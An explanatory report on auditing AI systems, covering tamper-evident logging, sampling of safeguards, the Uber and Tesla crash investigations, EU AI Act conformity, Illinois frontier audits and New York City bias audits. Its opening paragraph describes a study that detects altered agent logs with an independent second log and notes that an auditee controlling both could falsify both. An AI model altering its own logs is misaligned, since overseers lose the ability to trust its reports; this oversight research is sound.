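For agents, an independent program can keep a second log. Dai and colleagues recorded all traffic between the agent software and the model, and every process the agent started, then compared this record with the agent's own log. Using rules fixed in advance, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs as containing anything false. This was far better than any reader did, but the runs lasted at most seven minutes. The researchers also operated the second log themselves, whereas an auditee that controlled both logs could falsify both.

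### How much protection is worth the cost

Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest at least grade 1 for low-risk systems, grade 2 for high-risk ones and grade 3 for safety-critical ones, but call these levels provisional because nobody has tested them. Article 12 of the AI Act does not require tamper evidence, so the hiring tool's provider could comply with it using grade 1 logs.

Grade 2 still seems justified for the hiring tool because rejected applicants may dispute its rankings and the provider would have a motive to change them. Speed is not an obstacle, as Shaw's service typically handled 58.5 decisions a second for one customer and the hiring tool ranks one application every 158 seconds on average. The larger burdens are the staff time needed to protect the signing keys and investigate failed checks, and some lost availability, since a tool designed not to run without its log stops whenever the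 logging database fails. Grade 3 would be hard to justify, especially as the provider licenses its model and would need the supplier's cooperation to run it on attested hardware.

A low-risk tool, such as one that suggests times for interviews, needs much less. Its log is unlikely to become evidence in a dispute, and a user can correct a bad suggestion at once. An ordinary log, compared monthly with the calendar's count of meetings, should be enough. The company should add this comparison before any cryptography, because accidental omissions, which a hash chain would not reveal, are probably more common than forgery.

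Stronger protection also tends to mean keeping more data for longer, so Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend protecting only the records that an audit's conclusions depend on. For the hiring tool, these would include scores, versions and recruiters' decisions, but not routine messages about server temperature or disk space.

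## Using the record to check decisions and investigate failures

A log that an auditor has good reason to trust has two main uses. While the system is running normally, the auditor can sample the log to test whether a safeguard works. After a failure, investigators can use the log to work out what happened and why.

### Sampling decisions to test a safeguard

The provider of the hypothetical hiring tool relies on recruiters to reread a random 1 per cent of low-ranked applications, or 1,800 a year. These checks are its main way of noticing if the tool ranks people with career gaps too low. But a hurried recruiter could open each application and mark the person as unqualified without reading it properly. A program can confirm for all 1,800 checks that somebody opened the application and entered a decision. A person has to compare the CV with the job description to judge whether the decision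 was reasonable, which takes long enough that the auditor will want to check only a sample.

The auditor first defines the population, which here is every check due in 2028. Sampling only completed checks would leave out the ones that recruiters skipped. The auditor also defines a deviation, a case in which the safeguard failed. In this test, that is a check that nobody carried out, or one where the CV does not support the recruiter's decision. A missing CV also counts, since otherwise the provider could improve its result by losing files. The auditor receives the log's root hash before drawing the sample with a random number generator, so that any later change to the chosen entries can be detected.

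The sample size depends on the highest deviation rate the auditor will tolerate. If 5 per cent of checks were deviations, the chance of drawing 59 checks without finding one would be 0.95^59, or 4.8 per cent. With 58 it would be 5.1 per cent, so 59 is the smallest sample that gives 95 per cent confidence. For a limit of 1 per cent, the auditor needs a sample of 299, the same number as for clean test results.

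After finding no deviations in 59 checks, the auditor could report with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of the checks due in 2028 were deviations. Up to 89 checks could still be deviations. The conclusion covers only that year and would not apply to 2029 if the employers had hired new recruiters.

A sample of 59 allows no deviations, because a single one raises the upper bound to about 8 per cent. Even if the true rate were 1 per cent, well within the limit, 45 per cent of such samples would contain at least one deviation. An auditor who wants to tolerate one has to plan for 93 checks from the start. Adding another 34 checks only after finding a deviation in the first 59 raises the chance of passing a safeguard that fails 5 per cent of the time from 5 to 7.5 per cent.

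Random samples are poor at finding problems in small groups. Only about 82 of the 1,800 checks concern qualified people with a long career gap. If recruiters wrongly dismissed 20 of these people, the overall deviation rate would be 1.1 per cent, and a random sample of 59 would miss all 20 about half the time. Since the log contains the length of each gap, the auditor can reread every check on someone with a long gap.

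Rare harms need a targeted search too. Suppose the tool attaches one applicant's medical certificate to another person's file five times a year. A random sample of 299 of the 200,000 applications would have less than a 1 per cent chance of including one of these errors. It would be better to search for files in which the names do not match and to follow up complaints. The auditor should report the results of this search separately from those of the random sample, because entries chosen for signs of trouble are a poor guide to the overall rate.

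### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Uber's self-driving division had recordings that it could have sampled in this way. Its test cars carried a camera facing the operator, an employee who sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. Supervisors seldom watched the videos, usually only after someone reported a problem, and kept a record only if they found a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone policy. Nobody could tell how common this was without a count of the videos watched. If operators had used their phones on one trip in twenty, a random review of 59 trips would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those trips.

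On 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from a very full record in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber supplied data and video from the whole trip. Volvo's control modules had separately recorded the seconds around the impact, and the two sources agreed on how the car had moved.

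The driving system's log gave this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified the woman | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Detected her outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Predicted by turns that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
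| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still, then that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Found her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Found her fully in the car's path, with no room to steer around her, and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
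| 0.02 | 39 | No new classification | Lost control to the operator, who took the steering wheel |

To explain this sequence, investigators needed to know how Uber had designed the software. Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not use it to soften the impact. The falling speed is also misleading on its own, since the car was slowing for a right turn it had already planned.

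### Checking the log against other evidence

The operator told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse before driving and was using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. The camera facing her had recorded her putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console before the drive. The phone was then out of view, but the video showed her looking down towards that spot for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it.

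Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much better than the video of the road showed. The woman becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before the impact, so the video alone could have led them to conclude that even an attentive driver could hardly have avoided her. But in a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided or softened the collision.

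Simulations helped test other possible causes. Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with a later version of its software, which braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

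Both companies had an interest in these results. Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Uber had already changed its software in response to this crash. Volvo's result has better support, because an independent British laboratory repeated the scenario on a test track with a car and a dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and ruled out mechanical faults, operator fatigue and lack of training. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The simulations and the visibility test suggest that changing any one of several things could have prevented the death. A log can help establish that, but deciding which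 cause matters most requires judging what each party should have done.

### What only interviews and documents revealed

Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber's training prepared them for it. The company therefore knew about the hazard, but its software could not predict such a crossing. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times by then.

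Company documents and interviews also showed that the division had no formal safety plan, no safety department and no dedicated safety manager, a job the head of operations was supposed to do as well. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It reasoned that a new tablet had made the second operator's work easy enough for the driver to do. But the second operator had also watched the road, and might have objected to a colleague watching television.

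None of this was in the driving log, and Uber's record of earlier accidents would not have revealed it either. That record listed 37 crashes and incidents during automated driving, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Close calls with pedestrians would have been a better warning. Falco and colleagues proposed requiring companies to publish anonymised accident data, and wanted near misses in a public database too, so that outside researchers could look for patterns. An auditor can do something similar within one company by asking for a record of every time a person had to step in.

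### Benavides v. Tesla

The NTSB published its report on the Tempe crash 20 months after it happened. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a death in Florida, the plaintiffs needed about five and a half years to obtain the most important crash data.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He had overridden the system's speed limit by pressing the accelerator and was doing 62 mph when he reached down for a dropped phone. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

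The disputed data was a "collision snapshot" of what the car's cameras had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers right after the crash and then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. A member of the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on the servers too. Tesla later told the court that it had the data on its servers all along, which is hard to reconcile with that testimony.

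About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched the computer on, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it. Switching the computer on could trigger a software update and put the snapshot at risk. In 2024, the plaintiffs recovered the computer from the police and hired a hacker, who worked from a copy of its contents. He found the missing data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it.

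Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. The plaintiffs' lawyers thought it was deliberate. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence of intent, but ordered Tesla to pay for recovering the data.

Both sides then used the snapshot to support their cases. It showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At 62 mph, those distances correspond to about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. Tesla argued that the data showed McGee could have reacted in time if he had been watching the road. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds before reaching it. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned him that the road was ending. The jury still had to decide how a well-designed car would have responded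 to what it detected, which the snapshot could not show.

Other records in the case were available to Tesla before the crash. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months McGee had owned the car. He often got around them by putting the car in park and then back into drive. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. Like Uber with its videos, the company had evidence that a safeguard was failing and did little with it.

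In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. It is unclear how much the missing data influenced the verdict. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the evidence about the data had prejudiced the jury. Two experts interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) put more weight on Tesla's marketing, its weak driver monitoring and its failure to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, though one had not yet read the trial transcripts.

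In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that filed a brief supporting Tesla's position in July 2026, lists the appeal as pending. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages.

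### Reconstructing a failure across many decisions

A hiring tool's failures can seldom be traced to a single moment, so the investigator has to compare groups of decisions. Suppose a hospital group using the invented tool notices that few people with long career gaps now reach the top tenth. The provider should immediately suspend deletion of the relevant records. Before anyone restarts or updates the tool, the auditor should copy the log, the CVs and the software, store the copy's hash with an outside party, and work only from the copy. If the auditor waited for both sides' lawyers to agree on terms before copying, routine deletion might remove some of the evidence first.

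The timeline shows that release 3.3 replaced release 3.2 on 1 April. In March, 27 of 300 applicants with long gaps reached the top tenth, but in April only 12 of 300 did. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. The new release is an obvious possible cause, but the hospitals may also have advertised more senior jobs in April, or attracted applicants with less experience.

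To separate these causes, the auditor can run all of April's applications through release 3.2. If about 27 people with long gaps reach the top tenth, the software is probably responsible. If the number stays near 12, the jobs or the applicants have probably changed. Because a language model can give different scores to the same CV, the auditor should repeat each run several times.

If the software is responsible, the auditor can put the old components back one at a time. Suppose the old conversion program restores the March result. Comparing the two programs' converted texts might then show that the new program counts only experience gained since an applicant's last career gap. A nurse who worked eight years before a gap and one year after it would appear to have only one year of experience.

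The replay would not show why the provider released the program with this fault. The auditor would have to read the test records for release 3.3 and ask the manager who approved it whether any of the test CVs contained a long career gap.

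## Turning legal duties into audit tests

To judge whether the provider of the hypothetical hiring tool broke the law, an auditor who has found the fault in release 3.3 also needs to know which legal duties the provider had and what would count as a breach. Most laws state duties too broadly to test directly, so the auditor has to break each one into smaller statements that evidence can show to be true or false.

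### Finding the laws that apply

Which laws apply depends on where an organisation uses the system, in what sector, in what role and on what date. For the invented tool, the main ones covered here are:

| Duty | Who has it | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, and employers in the EU as deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, fundamental rights impact assessment | City governments and other public employers, but few private ones | 2 December 2027 |
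| AI Act, staff's AI literacy | The provider and employers in the EU | 2 February 2025, with softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| New York City's hiring law | Employers in New York City | July 2023 |
| Illinois's frontier AI law | Possibly the supplier of the language model | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Data protection and discrimination law apply as well, and a hospital that hires nurses has to follow healthcare rules on licences.

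If a hospital group retrained the tool on its own past hires, it might change the tool enough to become the provider under the law. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the original provider would then have to supply technical documentation, describe the tool's known failures and give the group access for testing.

A system already on the market by 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. According to the recitals, or explanatory notes, of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the exemption depends on when the first copy was sold, so a provider can keep selling an unchanged older system to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

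If the provider had begun selling the hiring tool in 2026, the auditor would have to decide whether the new conversion program in release 3.3 was a significant change. The program is a small part of the software, but it more than halved the number of people with long career gaps who reached the top tenth. The tests below avoid this question by assuming that the provider began selling the tool in the EU in January 2028.

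### Splitting three duties

Article 19 of the AI Act requires the provider to keep its logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. Article 4a, added in 2026, sets strict conditions for using sensitive data, such as health data, to look for bias. Article 4, the most open-ended of these duties, requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff.

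| Duty | Statement to test | Evidence | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | The log still holds every entry from the past six months | Application codes in employers' own records | Yes or no |
| Logs | The retention period is appropriate to the tool's purpose | The provider's written reasons | Judgement |
| Sensitive data | Synthetic, anonymised or other data could not do the job effectively | Results of the same check with such data | Judgement |
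| Sensitive data | Security is state of the art | Review by a security specialist | Judgement |
| Sensitive data | Only authorised staff saw the data | Access log, list of authorised staff | Yes or no |
| Sensitive data | No other party received or saw the data | Access log, contracts | Yes or no, once somebody defines "other party" |
| Sensitive data | The provider deleted the data after correcting the bias, or when the retention period ended if that came first | Deletion records, search of backups | Yes or no, once somebody defines "corrected" |
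| Sensitive data | The provider's records give reasons why the data was strictly necessary | Data protection records | Yes or no |
| AI literacy | The employer took measures | Course material, attendance lists | Yes or no |
| AI literacy | The measures covered everyone who uses the tool for the employer | User accounts, attendance lists | Yes or no |
| AI literacy | The measures suited the staff's knowledge and the people ranked | Course material, interviews | Judgement |

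The auditor should decide what counts as a failure before looking at the evidence. Suppose 240 people at the hospital group have accounts for the tool, but only 228 are on the training attendance lists. Nine of the missing twelve work for a recruitment agency. Article 4 covers people who use a system on the employer's behalf, so the employer should have included the agency's recruiters. If the other three joined last week and have already booked their training, a regulator would probably not treat their absence as a breach.

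Other answers depend on how the auditor reads the law. If the provider fixed a bias in April, confirmed the fix with a test in July and then deleted the health data, it was on time if "corrected" means the fix has been confirmed, but three months late if it means the fix has been made. "Other party" could include the auditor, who would then not be allowed to see the health data. The provider's staff would have to run the tests instead, as Amsterdam's staff did for Lighthouse Reports, and the auditor would have to rely partly on the provider being audited.

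In such cases, the auditor should record which interpretation it used, who supplied it, and whether another reasonable interpretation would change the result. Letting the audited company choose the definition, as EY did in its audit of Meta, gives the company influence over its own result.

The auditor also needs the right version of the law. Before July 2026, Article 4 required measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, so recruiters' poor test scores would have been direct evidence against an employer. Legislators decided this was too strict for many organisations and a burden on smaller ones. Under the new wording, no individual has to reach any particular level. Poor scores may still suggest that a course did not suit the people who took it, but they no longer show that the employer fell short of a required level.

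### How far binary rules can go

Five of the eleven statements in the table would fit the binary rules that Falco and colleagues hoped for, and two more would once somebody settled a definition. The other four depend on words such as "appropriate" and "effectively", which have no fixed threshold.

A rule that providers must keep logs for 15 months would suit the hiring tool, but for a network of street cameras it would mean storing enormous amounts of video of people who had done nothing wrong. Fifteen months might also be too short for a medical system whose mistakes take years to appear. A rule that every recruiter must have an hour of training would be easy to check, but an employer could comply by showing them an hour-long video about something else.

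Legislators sometimes define vague terms, but the definitions only partly clarify them. The European Union's 2026 amendments ban AI systems that can readily make intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the recitals, safeguards should be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, taking foreseeable misuse into account.

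An auditor can therefore test the safeguards in two practical ways, by comparing them with those of other companies and by asking for proof that they work. But "sufficiently" is also open to interpretation. An auditor who found that a filter let through one forbidden request in a thousand would still have to decide whether that was good enough. The state of the art also changes, so a filter that was adequate in January could become inadequate by December without being altered.

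Open wording lets one law cover both street cameras and hiring software, and makes it harder for a company to meet the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. But it also means that two competent auditors may disagree. Binary rules therefore seem best suited to questions of fact, such as whether the provider deleted a file, while judgements need published reasons that another auditor can challenge.

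### Who carries out the conformity assessment

Before selling a high-risk system or putting it into service, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. In some cases the provider does this itself, which the Act calls internal control. In others it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. The European Commission's copy of *Article 43* sets out which route providers must use, but it predates the 2026 changes to the rules for regulated products.

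| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, with harmonised standards applied in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system, with standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| System in any of the other seven listed areas, including hiring, education and law enforcement | The provider |
| System in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires |

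If a standard has been published with a restriction, the notified body needs to assess only the restricted part. Where standards are missing, the Commission can issue "common specifications" to take their place. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

Most high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product therefore need no outside audit. The provider of the hiring tool would follow the steps in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, which reproduces the Act's text. It would examine its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, and verify that its quality management system meets Article 17 and that it designed and developed the tool as documented. The manager who accepted the career-gap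 risk could also confirm that the tool complies.

A notified body also examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, but as an outsider. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it continues to monitor the quality management system after approving it. An employer that wants similar scrutiny of a hiring tool has to ask the provider for it or commission its own audit.

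The rules for regulated products are meant to avoid a second layer of assessment. If a product's own law lets the manufacturer skip assessment by an outside body, adding high-risk AI does not remove that option. But the manufacturer must have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments also moved machinery out of this group, and machinery law will contain the requirements for AI in those products.

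Internal control is practical because the provider knows the system best, and because requiring outside assessment could leave thousands of companies waiting for a small number of notified bodies. But a provider that overlooked a problem in its risk assessment may well overlook it again when it checks its own documents. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other seven areas after considering how well internal control works and how many notified bodies are available. Nobody can measure how well internal control works under the Act until the Act's duties begin.

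A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current deployer continues to use it. Changes that a system makes as it keeps learning are exempt if the provider specified them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. If the hiring tool retrained itself every month on recruiters' decisions, the provider could specify the permitted changes in advance, but an unplanned replacement of the language model could require a new assessment.

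### Which standards are ready

If a provider follows a harmonised standard, regulators presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. This presumption of conformity begins only once the standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, not when the standards bodies publish it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law before submitting it for citation.

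So far only one standard, on quality management, has completed this process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July 2026, and the citation followed on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a site that tracks technology regulation. The standard supports Article 17, which requires procedures for matters such as documentation and control of a system over its life. The hiring tool's provider could follow the standard closely and still have no presumption that its logs are adequate or that it has reduced the risk to people with career gaps.

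The standards on those subjects are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date for another standard, on cybersecurity. The quality management standard took about three months from adoption to citation. At that pace, the logging standard planned for the end of May would provide a presumption of conformity from around 1 September 2027, leaving providers three months before their duties start.

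A provider of a biometric system such as facial recognition could not choose internal control today, because the only cited standard covers the provider's management and not the requirements for the system itself. If the other standards and any common specifications are still missing in December 2027, all such providers will need a notified body, while providers of hiring tools will continue to assess themselves.

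Standards can supply some of the detail that Falco and colleagues wanted, but this gives the people who write them considerable influence over what the law means in practice. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission how open and inclusive the standard-setting process was. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent. This matters to auditors too, because they can apply an unclear clause more reliably if they know why its writers chose the wording.

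### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for standalone systems and a year later for those in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the change as a broad pause, since other parts of the Act already apply.

The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay. The standards and official guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that had to enforce the law and designate notified bodies. Without a standard, the hiring tool's provider would have had to guess what "appropriate" logging meant, and might have had to rebuild its system a year later. National authorities could also have read the same words differently, and an auditor would have had few agreed criteria to test against.

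The delay mainly harms the people these systems assess. At 200,000 applications a year, the hiring tool would rank about 267,000 applications during the extra 16 months, and the high-risk duties would cover none of them. Data protection and discrimination law would still apply, but rejected applicants seldom have the evidence to use them. The AI Act's logs should provide better evidence.

The exemption for older systems makes the delay more serious. A system that reaches the market before the new date can stay outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. A provider could therefore rush to sell a first copy in November 2027. It would then have a reason to avoid major improvements, including ones that would make the system fairer, because a significant redesign would make all the high-risk rules apply.

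The case for some delay was strong, because compliance with a law is hard to audit without usable criteria or working authorities. But legislators could have delayed the duties without giving more systems an open-ended exemption. The new dates are fixed, so if the remaining standards are late again, providers and auditors will face the same problem in December 2027. Under the recitals, the Commission should have the necessary support in place in time, but they include no fallback if it does not.

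### Illinois requires outside audits of frontier developers

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first American state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. It covers catastrophic risks, not ordinary uses such as hiring. Developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement follows a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

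Illinois bill SB0315 requires each large frontier developer to write, follow and publish a safety framework, and to update it every year. According to LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315*, the subjects the framework must address include how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, its cybersecurity and internal governance, third-party evaluations, and the risks of using its own models internally. The bill also sets rules on the auditor's access, the audit report and how long to keep it, and what becomes public.

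Access will determine how much these audits can establish. An auditor who reads only the published framework can check whether it covers the required subjects. To find out whether the developer followed it, the auditor needs internal records and interviews, which are available at the second assurance level described by Brundage and colleagues.

Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with because the developer hires its own auditor. Publishing the results gives outsiders a chance to notice a lenient audit, if the public version explains what the auditor tested and what the developer withheld.

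California and New York have no such audit requirement, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on what developers publish and report. The trade publication The Paypers compares the two laws in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California has required published frameworks since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and gives them 72 hours to report such an incident.

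Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the other two in its definitions and thresholds. Besides audits, the law adds stronger rules on internal whistleblowing and prevents local governments from regulating AI. If courts read that last provision broadly, it could stop Chicago from passing a hiring law like New York City's.

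The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. In California, a developer's false claim that it followed its framework might come to light only through a whistleblower or an accident, whereas an Illinois auditor should be able to look for one every year. Developers are unlikely to run a separate safety programme for each state, so people outside Illinois may benefit too.

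### Auditing a company against its own framework

The weakness of the Illinois approach is that the developer writes much of what the auditor tests. Suppose the hiring tool's language model comes from a large frontier developer, which promises in its framework to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons at least 30 days before release. The auditor can check this by comparing the test and release dates. If the developer promised only "appropriate testing", almost any test would do. A developer can therefore make an audit easier to pass by keeping its promises vague, and it can remove an inconvenient promise at the next yearly update.

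Defenders of the approach can reply that the law fixes the subjects a framework must address, so a developer cannot leave out cybersecurity. Because frameworks are public, researchers and customers can compare them and criticise a developer that promises less than its competitors. A legislature would also struggle to write detailed limits and keep them up to date. In the meantime, checking whether companies keep their promises is better than assuming they do.

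That reply is convincing about broken promises but much less so about weak ones. Public criticism works only if readers can tell a demanding promise from an empty one, and few people outside the field know how much testing a new model needs. An auditor could help by listing promises that are too vague to test and promises the developer has weakened since the previous audit. The list would not show that the developer had broken the law, but legislators could use it to see where they need to set a minimum requirement for a company's own framework.

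## Bias audits under New York City's hiring law

Under New York City's hiring law, auditors test employers' tools with a calculation that the city wrote, so a company cannot get an easier audit by making only vague promises. But the law sets no passing score, and an employer can keep using a tool whatever the result.

### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants for jobs in the city or employees for promotion. They may use the tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must publish a summary of the latest audit on their website, with the date they started using the tool. They must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice of the tool and of the qualifications it will assess. Candidates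 can ask for another selection process, but employers don't have to offer one.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The employer, not the tool's provider, is responsible for meeting these duties, although the employer can ask the provider to arrange the audit.

The auditor compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. If the tool selects people, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. The impact ratio is then:

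impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

In the city's own example, 667 of 1,390 men (48 per cent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 per cent) move forward, so the women's impact ratio is 0.98. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample instead of the selection rate.

Many people compare the ratio with 0.8 because of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US federal hiring guidelines. Under those guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice puts the group at a disadvantage (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). The rule is not the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it even as a warning level.

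The impact ratio is unreliable for small groups. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as these women do, but must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate.

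### An invented audit with missing data

Suppose an employer in New York City uses the hypothetical hiring tool to select people for a first telephone interview. The tool selects 200 of 400 men and 168 of 400 women, so the women's ratio is 0.84. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool selected 40 of them. The city's rule leaves these 200 people out of the calculation and requires the auditor only to report how many there were. The result could look very different if their sex were known:

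| Who the 200 people are | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so left out | 200 of 400 (50%) | 168 of 400 (42%) | Women 0.84 |
| 100 men and 100 women, with 20 selected from each | 220 of 500 (44%) | 188 of 500 (37.6%) | Women 0.85 |
| All women | 200 of 400 (50%) | 208 of 600 (34.7%) | Women 0.69 |
| All men | 240 of 600 (40%) | 168 of 400 (42%) | Men 0.95 |
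| The 40 selected are men and the 160 rejected are women | 240 of 440 (54.5%) | 168 of 560 (30%) | Women 0.55 |

The extreme cases are unlikely, but the ratio would also fall below 0.8 in less extreme ones. If the tool selected 20 per cent of both the men and the women in the unknown group, the ratio would fall below 0.8 if at least 133 of the 200 were women.

The auditor may conclude that, among the 800 people who stated their sex, the tool selected women at 84 per cent of the rate for men. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so the auditor should not dismiss it just because the ratio is above 0.8. The auditor may also conclude that the employer has met the law's requirement to calculate and publish the figures by sex.

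The auditor cannot conclude that the ratio for all 1,000 applicants is above 0.8, or that the tool is free of bias. The gap by itself does not prove discrimination either. The auditor should also ask why the tool selected 20 per cent of people who left the question blank, compared with 46 per cent of the others. For example, the tool might be giving low scores to incomplete forms.

### What 116 published audits contained

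Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They knew of no central city collection, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for each tool and type of job as one audit. Some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers saved permanent copies. They entered the figures in a single dataset and checked each entry against the original report.

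In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex, where the groups are more numerous and often smaller. In 54 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate as the law requires. Auditors often disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

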